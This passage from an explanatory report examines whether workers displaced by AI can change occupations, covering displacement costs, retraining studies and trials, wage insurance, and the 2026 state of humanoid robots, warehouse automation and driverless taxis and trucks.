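The explanation rests on only two periods, which differed in many other ways. No comprehensive task descriptions exist for 1900, so the economists assumed that occupations with relatively more cognitive work in 1980 also had relatively more in 1900. An alternative explanation, that changing jobs was easier a century ago, is unlikely because many people who took factory work had to leave a farm for a city and had less insurance against a period without pay.

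The finding is about how people enter growing occupations, which is only part of a displaced worker's problem. A 45-year-old clerk who could not learn programming in 1985 could often carry on as a clerk. A clerk whose job disappears has to find other work, and may move within weeks but end up worse off, in a badly paid job in an unfamiliar occupation.

### Easy tools and changing destinations

Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025), in *Skill Specificity and the Pace of Technological Change*, suggest that workers could adapt to large language models faster than they did to computers, because the models may be fairly easy to use with the skills people already have. They add that if more advanced uses of AI require highly specific skills, the adjustment could again be slow and depend mainly on new workers.

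AI tools that are easy to learn mostly help people who keep their jobs. A bookkeeper may learn to use an AI program in an afternoon, but this will not save her job if the firm needs half as many bookkeepers. Other people can learn the program just as quickly, so knowing how to use it is unlikely to raise her pay for long. In the 1980s, computer skills paid well because few people had them, and the higher pay gave young people a reason to learn them.

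Workers who can use a chatbot also don't necessarily have the skills that firms want. Tambe (2026), in *From Mainframes to Machine Learning*, compared job postings with workers' résumés and found that the gap between what firms need and what workers can do is wide when a technology is new, narrows, and later widens again. On this evidence, workers who retrain for AI-related jobs now do so when firms' requirements are especially hard to meet.

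AI may also be changing the jobs that displaced workers could move into. Heck, Muro and colleagues (2026), in *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs*, count more than 15 million American workers without four-year degrees in jobs highly exposed to AI. Nearly 11 million of them are in "Gateway" occupations, where people have traditionally gained skills before moving to better-paid work. Almost half of the routes from Gateway occupations to higher-paying jobs are highly exposed to AI.

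This is the best available evidence that AI could affect both a worker's present job and the job they would usually move to next. But it measures only exposure, and many exposed jobs will survive. An office assistant hoping to become an office manager could even gain if AI makes the manager's job easier to learn.

### What losing a job costs

Economists estimate the effects of displacement by comparing people who lost their jobs with similar people who kept theirs, as Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan did in an influential 1993 study. Manning and Aguirre (2026) review this and later work in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* They report that earnings can fall immediately and remain lower for more than a decade. Other research in their review links displacement to unstable incomes for 15 to 20 years and to a higher risk of death.

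Older workers usually find it harder to recover after losing a job. Henry Farber found that people aged 55 to 64 who lost a job around the Great Recession were about 16 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35 to 44. Kenneth Couch and Dana Placzek found that older workers' earnings losses were more than twice those of younger workers. Older people are also less likely to retrain, relocate or change occupation, and they have fewer working years left to earn back the cost of training.

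Younger workers can lose more over a career than older workers, even if they lose a smaller share of their pay each year. In one study, displaced young men earned 18.3% less than expected at first and 9.1% less after five years. If the 9% loss lasted for a forty-year career, it would add up to 3.6 years' pay, whereas a 60-year-old who earned 20% less until retiring at 65 would lose one year's pay. Recent research also finds the heaviest losses among the youngest and oldest workers.

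Studies conflict on whether displaced graduates lose more than less educated workers. Breno Braga found that displaced American workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages, compared with 3% for those who had not finished high school. Braga attributes the gap to graduates losing more firm-specific training. In Sweden, Susan Athey and colleagues found that more educated workers lost less.

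The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Total earnings fall when people are out of work, but wages are measured only among those with jobs. A graduate may find a job sooner than a school-leaver but take a larger pay cut, and a worker near the minimum wage can't take much of a pay cut. Sweden and the United States also differ in how they set wages and support the unemployed. So it isn't safe to assume that a degree will reduce displaced office workers' losses or increase them.

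Frank Neffke and colleagues found that displaced workers who moved into jobs demanding more skill caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved into less demanding jobs never did. Another study in the same review found that a 10-point increase in skill transferability reduced earnings losses by only 1% to 4%, so even workers with transferable skills can lose a lot.

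#### When the occupation grows and the worker still loses

Workers can lose out even if technology increases demand for their occupation, according to Dimitris Papanikolaou of Northwestern University's Kellogg School in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”* (2025), a published comment on Manning and Aguirre's work. He draws on research he did with colleagues that followed the earnings of individual Americans between 1980 and 2010.

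"Technology and Labor Displacement: Evidence from Linking Patents with Worker-Level Data" uses the text of patents to separate inventions that replaced workers in routine tasks from inventions that helped workers with other tasks. The first kind reduced employment and pay in the affected occupations and lowered the earnings of people already working in them. The second kind raised demand for the occupation and newcomers' earnings, but incumbents' earnings fell modestly. Those losses were concentrated among older workers and people who had earned more than their colleagues in the same occupation and industry.

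Experienced people probably lost earnings because they had been paid for skills that the new technology made less useful, and they lacked the skills that replaced them. More than half of the average loss came from people who changed employers and took a large cut in earnings, which often means they were pushed out. The same thing happened to established telephone operators, whose occupation, unlike this one, was not growing.

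The payroll data so far show the opposite age pattern for AI from earlier technologies. Experienced workers are mostly keeping their jobs, while firms are hiring fewer beginners. The earlier pattern could still appear if firms create new work around AI that their current workers cannot do.

### Who is in a position to move

Manning and Aguirre tried to identify the workers who would cope worst if AI displaced them. Their "adaptive capacity" index covers 356 occupations and about 96% of American workers. For each occupation, it gives equal weight to workers' savings, the number of jobs near where they live, the share aged 55 or over, and how well their skills transfer to other occupations.

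The skills part of the index works like the distance measure in reverse. It compares an occupation's skills with those of every other occupation, and gives more weight to occupations that employ many people and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to grow. An occupation with 1 million workers that the Bureau expects to shrink by 10% counts as 900,000.

Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with adaptive capacity above the median worker's. Another 6.1 million are in the lowest quarter for adaptive capacity, and about 4.5 million are in between. An occupation's score on the adaptive capacity index is the percentage of American workers with lower adaptive capacity.

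| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Web designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |

The three groups of clerks and secretaries in the table make up more than four-fifths of the 6.1 million workers. About 86% of these workers are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The 6.1 million make up a larger share of the workforce in university towns and state capitals, where big institutions employ many administrative staff.

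The index is a better guide to who could afford to be out of work than to who could change occupation quickly. Exposure to AI correlates with larger savings (0.59) and living near more jobs (0.43), but only weakly with transferable skills (0.23). Savings help people by letting them search for longer, but Manning and Aguirre cite research in which severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened job searches without noticeably raising later wages.

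A bigger problem with the 26.5 million figure is that the skills measure does not account for whether AI also affects the occupations a worker could move to. A web designer scores well partly because the same skills are useful in many other jobs, but some of those jobs are also heavily exposed to AI. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that most of their evidence on job loss comes from local layoffs, where related occupations elsewhere were still hiring. They also point out that if many clerks moved into childcare, they could change conditions there, even though AI does little of the work.

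Papanikolaou objects that exposure does less harm when it is confined to a few of a job's tasks, because workers can shift their time to the others. He would also weight the four parts of the index by how much each reduces losses, and would try including home equity, which is many households' main form of saving.

These objections make the 6.1 million figure a poor forecast of job losses, as Manning and Aguirre themselves say. It is more useful for showing where help would matter most if clerical jobs disappeared quickly.

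### Two studies of the same retraining programme

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) provides most federally funded help for American jobseekers. Most people who use it get job matching or careers advice, while a minority get funded training, such as a course in nursing or data analysis. Two groups of researchers studied the programme's records and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

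Hyman, Lahey and colleagues found in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025) that training raises earnings for people from occupations highly exposed to AI. The gain grew from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024. Most of the increase came from people moving to less exposed occupations, and a smaller part came from more courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

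Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, found that the US retraining programme they studied rarely moves people into work that is harder to automate. Among participants whose records were good enough to tell, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Julian Jacobs works at Google DeepMind, an AI developer, and at the University of Oxford.

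| | Hyman and colleagues | Jacobs and Canedy |
|---|---|---|
| Main group studied | People who received training | Everyone who received personal help, about 5% of whom trained |
| Comparison | Similar jobseekers who got only job-search help | The same people before they joined |
| Outcome | Quarterly earnings | An index of pay and routine work |
| Less automatable work means | Fewer tasks that AI could do | Less routine work |

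The most important difference is whom they studied. If only one participant in twenty gets training, findings about all participants are mostly about careers advice. Jacobs and Canedy also looked at trainees separately, and those results are closer to Hyman's. About 76% of trainees earned more after adjusting for inflation, and 39% moved to jobs with less routine mental work, compared with 22% of those who did not train.

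The studies also measure success differently. Jacobs and Canedy's index runs from −1 to 1, with half the weight on the change in pay and a quarter each on changes in routine mental and routine manual work. The median participant scored 0.01, or almost no change. If an office clerk became a warehouse packer at slightly higher pay, Hyman and colleagues would count this as a move to a less exposed job, because AI can do much less of a packer's work than of a clerk's. But packing is repetitive manual work, so the same move might score close to zero on Jacobs and Canedy's index, or even below it.

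Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge that someone who leaves routine work for a job as an analyst scores well on their index but becomes more exposed to AI. They based the index on routine work because computers and earlier machines mainly automated that kind of work between 2017 and 2023, when AI had little effect on jobs. The index is a reasonable way to judge how the programme dealt with past automation, but a poor guide to whether the programme moves people into jobs less exposed to AI.

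#### Is $3,000 a quarter believable?

People often enrol in training just after their earnings have dropped, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of training. Suppose a cashier normally earns $6,000 a quarter, but the shop cuts her hours and she earns $4,000 in the quarter before she loses her job. She takes a course and then earns $6,000 a quarter again, a rise of $2,000, but she might have recovered without the course.

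Hyman and colleagues account for this recovery by comparing each trainee with a similar jobseeker who did not train. If the cashier's match also recovers to $6,000, the estimated gain from training is zero. Jacobs and Canedy think much of the pay growth in their data is this kind of recovery. Trainees had earned about half as much as other participants before joining, so they had more room to catch up.

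Even after matching, people who sign up for a six-month course may be more determined than those who do not, or may have an employer in mind. Occupation records are also incomplete, because local offices can choose whether to report them. In the August 2025 version of Hyman and colleagues' paper, 22% of training records had occupation codes, and the final sample included 109,038 of about 1.67 million. Jacobs and Canedy started with 23 million records, but the part of their index that depends on occupation seems to cover only about 1% of them.

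Hyman's August version also found that returns to training were highest in years when employers were most short of workers. People who trained for jobs highly exposed to AI gained $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than exposed workers who chose more general training. If good results depend on a shortage of workers, they may be much weaker when many people lose their jobs at once.

Both studies mainly cover workers on modest incomes. Karen Ni, one of Hyman's co-authors, told the Harvard Gazette in *AI took your job — can retraining help?* that the results should not be generalised to everyone. People in the sample earned about $40,000 a year on average and could have lost their jobs for any reason, such as the closure of a regional office.

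### What randomised trials found

Trials that offer training places at random prevent differences in motivation from biasing the results, because people who get an offer are on average as motivated as those who don't. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, by the independent researcher David Roodman and Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff, combines 56 such studies from the United States. Each offer of a place raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by about $1,000 a year, and cost about $13,000. The government recovered more than half of its spending through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly broke even overall.

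Hyman's $3,000 a quarter would be $12,000 a year, about twelve times the average in the trials. Part of the gap arises because the trial averages include people who turned the offer down, and the programmes, workers and years also differ. But a gap this large is a reason to suspect that some of the $3,000 reflects who chose to train and how easy it was to find work in 2022.

Some programmes did much better than average. Sector programmes work with employers in a growing industry and place people directly into jobs there. A few have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year, according to Workshift, a publication about education and work. They screen applicants intensively and let employers help decide what to teach. Attempts to copy them have often failed, partly because building relationships with local employers takes years.

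Year Up, one of the best-known training programmes, is full-time and lasts a year. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Year Up’s Original Model* (2026) describes a trial with 2,544 low-income adults aged 18 to 24, who trained for jobs in information technology and financial services. Both industries are now heavily exposed to AI. A programme that succeeds by following employers' demand can change its courses, but that doesn't update the training its graduates have already received.

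The people in most of these trials were young or poor, and the courses took about six months. According to Workshift, the review warns that such programmes are not designed for skilled professionals, who may need years of retraining to earn what they did before. So the trials offer little direct evidence about a 50-year-old accountant or insurance underwriter.

Retraining would also be expensive. Training all 6.1 million vulnerable clerical and administrative workers at $13,000 each would cost about $79 billion, while WIOA now spends about $500 million a year on training vouchers for some 200,000 people. Even with that money, raising employment by an average of two or three percentage points would leave most of the people without jobs still looking for work. Anthropic concludes that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale. Anthropic sells AI,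 and its economist co-wrote the review, but this conclusion goes against its interest, because the company would benefit if people thought retraining could solve the problem.

Most people who change occupations, however, learn the new job from the employer that hires them rather than in a formal programme. This may be why models can give retraining a bigger role than the trials suggest. For example, *Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, simulates a ninefold increase in exposure to AI over 20 years and finds no widespread displacement, with long-run unemployment staying below 6.5%. One reason is that workers in the model retrain, so whether the result would hold in practice depends partly on how easily real workers can do the same.

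### Proposals for helping people move

Anthropic recommends testing and expanding the most promising training programmes now, starting by rapidly expanding one leading programme for a specific group of workers. The evidence supports this more than a general increase in training, because the average course does little and nobody yet knows how to copy the best ones reliably.

Apprenticeships are another option because they include a job from the start. Jacobs and Canedy found them associated with the best results in their data, though people chose to enter them, which may explain some of the results. Rachel Lipson, a former adviser in the Biden administration, points to France, where reforms backed by a large government subsidy for each apprentice more than doubled the number of apprentices to 1 million in five years. She warns that governments can end up paying for training that firms would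 have provided anyway. She also argues that training cannot make up for a lack of entry-level jobs, so policymakers need to know whether young people lack skills or employers aren't hiring.

Other proposals would compensate the many displaced workers expected to earn less in their next job. Wage insurance pays them part of the difference between their old and new wages, usually for a limited time. If a bookkeeper on $5,000 a month took a job at $4,000, a scheme covering half the gap would pay $500 a month. The United States has tried this for workers displaced by foreign trade, and recent research cited by Jacobs and Canedy suggests that it helped people return to work sooner and earn more in the long run. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan proposes insurance for workers affected by AI.

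For a 58-year-old worker, such payments probably make more sense than a two-year course, and they don't require anyone to predict which occupations will be safe. But they work only if there is another job to take.

### Is moving slower this time?

The claim is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is true. Researchers would need to follow people displaced by AI until they settled in new occupations, and compare them with people displaced by earlier technologies. AI has displaced too few established workers, and too recently, for such a comparison. Job searches have lengthened in occupations exposed to AI, but a longer search may end in the same occupation and may have other causes.

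Earlier moves between occupations were often slow, and a fair comparison with AI should take that into account. Some telephone operators were still out of work or in lower-paid occupations ten years after dial service was introduced, and men over 30 hardly moved into computer-intensive occupations over four decades. Teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, had an easier move because truck driving was so close to their old work, so they are a poor standard for other workers.

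Specialised skills are the weaker reason to expect workers displaced by AI to struggle to change occupations. AI tools are easier to learn than computers were, and many exposed professionals have savings and live near other employers. Clerical workers have less savings and fewer employers nearby, and retraining helps them only modestly on average. A stronger reason is that AI may affect the nearest alternative jobs at the same time, which would make past evidence from local layoffs too optimistic. How much that matters depends on the occupations that AI affects least. The trainees in Jacobs and Canedy's data already rely on these occupations. About one in six became a heavy truck driver, and many others went into nursing.

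## Whether robots will close off physical work

The trainees who became truck drivers and nurses moved into work that an office program cannot do. Earlier, factories took in people who left the farms, offices and shops took in people who left the factories, and people who lost office jobs could still drive, cook, build or look after the sick. Many people think AI will close off both office and physical work, because the methods that produced programs for office work can also produce programs that move robots. A displaced bookkeeper who looked for warehouse work, or a warehouse worker who looked for office work, would then find machines already doing it.

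Machines have reduced factory and office work at the same time before. In the United States, industrial robots and office computers both spread in the 1990s, and factory and clerical work both declined over the next two decades. Many people without degrees moved into care, catering, cleaning and security, often for less pay, because neither robots nor computers could do that work. Whether people displaced by AI can do the same depends on whether robots can soon do those jobs too, more cheaply than people and in large enough numbers to affect employment.

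### Why physical work resisted automation

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts fairly easily, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". He attributed this pattern, which became known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and these skills feel effortless because the brain does an enormous amount of unconscious processing. People have done arithmetic for only a few thousand years, so it feels hard even though it takes very little computing.

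When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an IBM employee moved the pieces for it. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, learned to fold towels it had never seen before. It did so reliably but took about 25 minutes per towel. A towel has no fixed shape, so the robot had to keep picking it up and turning it to find the corners. A hotel cleaner deals with sheets, wet floors and a guest's phone lost in the bedding within half an hour.

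As a result, many jobs that need little schooling were among the hardest to automate, so they remained available to displaced clerks and factory workers. But Moravec's paradox only describes what was hard with the methods of the time. Translating a letter was also hard for computers until programs could learn from examples. Moravec expected machines to catch up as computers became more powerful.

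### Robots that learn their movements

An ordinary industrial robot is an arm that repeats movements a technician has programmed. It can weld the same seam thousands of times a day to within a fraction of a millimetre, if every part arrives in the same place. Engineers therefore arrange the factory around the robot, with clamps to hold the parts and fences to keep people out. This is worthwhile in a plant that makes the same car door for years, but not in a kitchen or a hospital ward.

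Newer robots run vision-language-action models. The model takes in camera images, the position of the robot's joints and an instruction in ordinary words, such as "put the cup in the sink". It produces the next stretch of movement, often about a second long. The robot makes that movement and repeats the process with new images, so it can adjust if someone has pushed the cup aside.

Engineers usually train these models on demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task many times by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the joint movements. Engineers then train the model to predict, from each image, the movement the person made next.

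Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) showed why progress in chatbots might carry over to robots. Its engineers started with a model trained on text and pictures from the web, and wrote robot movements as strings of numbers so the model could produce them the same way it produces words. In situations its robot training had not covered, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, against 32% for its predecessor, which lacked the web training. It still failed more than a third of the time, which would be unacceptable in a warehouse worker.

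#### Why the training data are scarce

People have spent decades posting writing online, where AI companies could collect it, but nobody has kept a comparable record of movement. Google's engineers needed 13 robots and 17 months to gather the 130,000 demonstrations behind RT-2's predecessor. In 2024 the start-up Physical Intelligence trained a leading robot model on about 10,000 hours of recordings, a little over one year of continuous work. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model, released the same year, on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), which a person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 85,000 years to read. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, has called the difference a "100,000-year data gap".

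Touch data is the scarcest kind of data for training robots. A video of someone peeling an egg shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Robots could record the pressure, but touch sensors wear out quickly, and recordings from one design of hand may be of little use to a robot with another. Robots can practise walking millions of times in simulation, and this has worked well because the forces of a leg hitting a floor are fairly easy to calculate. Cloth, wet surfaces and soft food are much harder to simulate accurately.

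Robots could collect the data while working, but nobody will pay for their work until they have learned to do it. Tesla avoided this problem with its cars because customers drove them and the cars recorded the driving. It has no such fleet of robots, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of its Optimus humanoids and have them practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). If 20,000 robots practised for 20 hours a day, they would record as many hours in about five years as the 85,000 years of reading. The comparison is loose, since a robot that folds the same shirt all day learns less than someone who reads a new page every minute. Still, money can reduce the data shortage, and both companies and the Chinese government are spending on it.

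### What industrial robots did to employment

Factories already have far more robots than any humanoid maker will sell this decade. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories were using 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. They installed over 600,000 that year, including 354,000 in China and almost 38,500 in the United States.

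The best-known estimate of their effect on workers is by Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*. They compared 722 American commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, from 1990 to 2007. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they estimated its exposure from its industries:

exposure = Σ (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

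If carmakers add 8 robots per thousand workers and other industries add none, a town with 30% of its jobs in car making has an exposure of 2.4 robots per thousand workers, and a town with 2% has an exposure of 0.16. If employment falls more in the first town, robots are a possible cause. But American carmakers might have bought robots because their business was in trouble, and that trouble would have reduced employment anyway. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the rate at which the same industries in Europe had adopted robots, which local problems in Michigan would not have affected.

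Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If six in ten adults work, there are about 1,700 adults for every 1,000 workers, so a 0.2-point drop is a little over three jobs per robot. The area that adopted the robot lost more, about six jobs, because cheaper goods helped employment elsewhere. No group of occupations in the affected areas grew enough to make up for the losses. At three jobs per robot, the 38,500 robots that American factories installed in 2025 would displace fewer than one worker in a thousand, and the effect would be smaller still because some of them only replaced older robots.

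Other studies found smaller losses or none. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) covered 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found that robots raised productivity growth by about 0.36 percentage points a year without significantly reducing total hours worked, although less skilled workers' share of those hours fell. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that robots removed factory jobs in Germany but that new service jobs fully offset the loss. Existing factory workers became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new role, while young people entering the workforce found fewer factory jobs. This resembles the age pattern in the American payroll data on AI.

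Results from studies of individual firms are even more positive. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021), in *Robots and Firms*, found that Spanish manufacturers that bought robots later employed more people than similar firms that did not. But some of their growth came at the expense of rivals without robots, which cut jobs. Firm studies can therefore miss job losses that appear when researchers compare whole areas.

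The American and German results may both be right. German industry exports heavily, and its unions and works councils often accept lower pay rises in return for job security. Robots reduced factory work in both countries, but the countries differed in how many local service jobs people could move into. Makers of humanoid robots hope their machines will do those service jobs next.

### Humanoid robots in late 2026

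Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people so that they can work in places and with tools built for people. Counts of how many humanoid robots companies shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | Over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone |
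| Committee of 100 (China) | More than 40,000 from China alone |

*Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives most of these counts. The highest comes from *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. The two largest figures come from Chinese industry bodies, which have a reason to report high numbers. The figure from IDC, a market research company, is in the middle, and IDC recorded growth of 432% over a year earlier.

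IDC's estimates suggest that most of these robots are not doing anyone's job. About 70% went to research laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data, according to Sellers (2026) in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*. The other 30%, or about 7,500 robots, went into practical work, up from about 16% in 2025. But Smart Analytics Global puts more than 70% of shipments in industrial and commercial use, as reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The two firms probably define "commercial" differently, since a robot that greets visitors in a showroom could be counted either way. Even on Smart Analytics' figures, only about 13,000 robots would be at work, compared with 5 million factory robots.

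#### Robots with jobs

BMW used humanoid robots from the American company Figure AI for 11 months at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts and helped produce over 30,000 cars. Figure reports that they ran for more than 1,250 hours, which works out to about 72 parts an hour. A full-time worker would work that many hours in a little over seven months. Figure has since retired that model, and BMW is testing another company's humanoid in Leipzig to supplement its existing machines.

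Digit, a robot made by Agility Robotics, has the longest record of paid work. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO, it has moved more than 100,000 totes, which are plastic boxes for carrying goods. That is about four months of work for a person moving 150 totes an hour. At Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and car parts, Digit moved about 25,000 totes with roughly 98% accuracy, according to Agility's filing with American regulators. If the other 2% were errors, a person had to deal with about 500 totes. That takes little time in total, but it is expensive if someone has to stay nearby to do it.

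Agility's filing also shows that its business is small. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. Agility's Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customers' sites, about as many hours as 33 people work in a year. The company expects to have around 800 of its next model in use in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035. These projections come from a document meant to attract investors, although one customer has placed orders worth more than $300 million, enough for roughly 560 to 750 robots at Agility's prices.

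Chinese factories are moving faster. In June, eight robots from the Shanghai company Agibot worked around the clock for several days on a tablet production line in Nanchang, loading, unloading and moving parts to within a millimetre, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The first workstation took about four months to set up, but copies of it took one to two weeks. A robot's training can be copied, whereas each new worker has to learn the job from the beginning. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* describes similar groups of Agibot machines on lines for electronics and car parts. Yet Zhan Kun, who runs Agibot's supply chain, said the main obstacle to large-scale use was finding enough profitable work for the robots, more than building them.

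GXO has the largest publicly announced plan for humanoid robots in Western warehouses. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that GXO and the Texan company Apptronik will start trials in 2027 in picking, packing, sorting and moving boxes. If the robots meet agreed targets for productivity and safety, GXO could use up to 1,000 of them over four years. GXO has about 150,000 workers at around 1,000 sites, so the full plan would average about one robot per site.

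#### Tesla's production line

Tesla told investors in its second-quarter report that it had started building a production line for Optimus in Fremont, California, after removing the lines for two of its car models. The new line produced its first robots in the autumn. It is designed to make a million robots a year, but Elon Musk said in October that reaching that rate would take at least another year, and that Tesla would start delivering robots to other companies around the end of 2027. In July 2024 he had hoped to be making them in high volume for other companies in 2026.

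According to Lambert, the hands are the hardest part of the hardware. Fingers must be soft enough to hold delicate things and tough enough to survive constant wear, and unlike skin they do not heal. Musk also named the robot's AI and its durability as difficulties, including keeping it from wearing out after a month. 易 (2026) notes in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla published no figures for Optimus output, orders or sales, and left the space for production capacity blank in its results. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, so a shortage of any one can hold up production.

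The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) forecast in January that fewer than 100 companies would take humanoids beyond the experimental stage through 2028, and fewer than 20 would use them in regular production in manufacturing and supply chains. It found that humanoids could not yet unload trailers, pick from mixed goods or deal with exceptions in a busy warehouse. Agibot's progress since January makes the forecast look somewhat cautious, but Western companies are still mostly running trials.

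Gartner's doubts are about the human shape. It expects robots with wheels and a telescopic arm to move boxes and check stock better than humanoids, while using less energy and breaking down less often. These robots can displace warehouse workers just as humanoids could. IFR (2026) counts almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025, 117,000 of them for transport and logistics. IDC (2026) put humanoid shipments that year at just over 18,000, less than a tenth of the IFR total. Humanoid shipments alone therefore understate how far machines have already entered warehouses.

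### What an hour of robot work costs

IDC estimates that humanoid sales in the first half of 2026 came to more than $740 million, or about $29,600 a robot. If such a robot works 2,400 hours a year for five years, it costs $2.47 an hour. If it works at half a person's speed, it costs $4.93 for each hour of human work it does. These figures leave out upkeep, electricity and supervision, but a robot that could do warehouse work at that price would limit warehouse wages much as the $4 program limited the bookkeeper's.

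But the average price understates the cost of an industrial robot, because most of the robots it covers were cheaper models for laboratories, classrooms and shows. Agility's filing gives prices for Digit, a robot that does paid work. Renting one costs $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 set-up fee, or about $535,000 over five years. Buying one costs $200,000, plus $20,000 for set-up and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, or about $400,000 over the same period.

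| | Average humanoid | Digit, bought | Digit, rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost over five years | $29,600 | $400,000 | $535,000 |
| Per hour, over 12,000 hours | $2.47 | $33.33 | $44.58 |
| Per hour of human work, at half speed | $4.93 | $66.67 | $89.17 |
| Per hour, over 24,000 hours | $1.23 | $16.67 | $22.29 |

Suppose a warehouse worker costs an employer $28 an hour, including benefits. Over 12,000 hours, Digit costs more than the worker even if it is just as fast. Over 24,000 hours, or 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, for five years, a bought Digit is cheaper if it works at least 60% as fast as a person, and a rented one if it works at least 80% as fast. Digit therefore has to work long hours at high speed to save money, and waiting for a person to free a jammed box reduces both its working time and its average speed. The Robot Report lists an operating time of 16 hours and a carrying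 limit of 35 pounds for Digit, so it could work the hours but not lift everything a person can.

Employers also pay to test whether a robot works for them. Agility charges about $500,000 for a trial in a customer's own building. ABI Research finds that most robotics projects fail during installation, testing and expansion, not at purchase. Installing robots requires the same kind of reorganisation that delayed the adoption of electric motors and is now slowing the use of AI in offices, and cheaper robots do not remove the need for it.

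Robot prices in the United States could stay well above those in China for years. Chinese companies built about 95% of the humanoids in IDC's count, and the United States now restricts imports of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids, although IFR notes that ordinary industrial arms are exempt. US prices will probably still fall, as the price of the Model T did, and robots would then need only better software to do physical work at low cost.

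### Driverless taxis and trucks

When trucks replaced horses, many teamsters probably became truck drivers. Driving is still one of the largest occupations that people can enter after a few weeks of training. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 2.2 million heavy truck drivers in the United States.

Driverless taxis are past the trial stage. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had 3,067 cars at the end of 2025, judging by the number it recalled that December to fix how they behaved around school buses. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week. If a full-time driver completes 80 rides a week, Waymo was doing the work of about 5,000 drivers. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service reported 250,000 driverless rides in a week in autumn 2025.

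Tesla is much further behind. Its taxis had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) without a driver by the end of September 2026, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. Fifty taxi drivers might cover that distance in a year. But the total had grown several times over in one quarter, and in September Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a car designed to drive itself. American safety regulators have asked Tesla 21 questions about how it certified that the Cybercab meets federal standards.

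Driverless trucks have made less progress. Aurora, an American company, began running trucks without drivers between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although the computer went on driving. Aurora then planned to have hundreds of driverless trucks on the road by the end of 2026. Even 500 of them, each driving as many hours a day as two people legally can, would do the work of about 1,000 of the 2.2 million truck drivers.

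Long-distance driving is likely to be automated first because motorways have no pedestrians or traffic lights. Truckers also back into crowded yards, check the brakes, secure the load and deal with warehouses about missing pallets. Companies could split the job by having computers drive between depots and people drive the last few miles, which would mean more local jobs and fewer long-distance ones. Local drivers sleep at home, but they would probably have to compete with people who had lost long-distance jobs.

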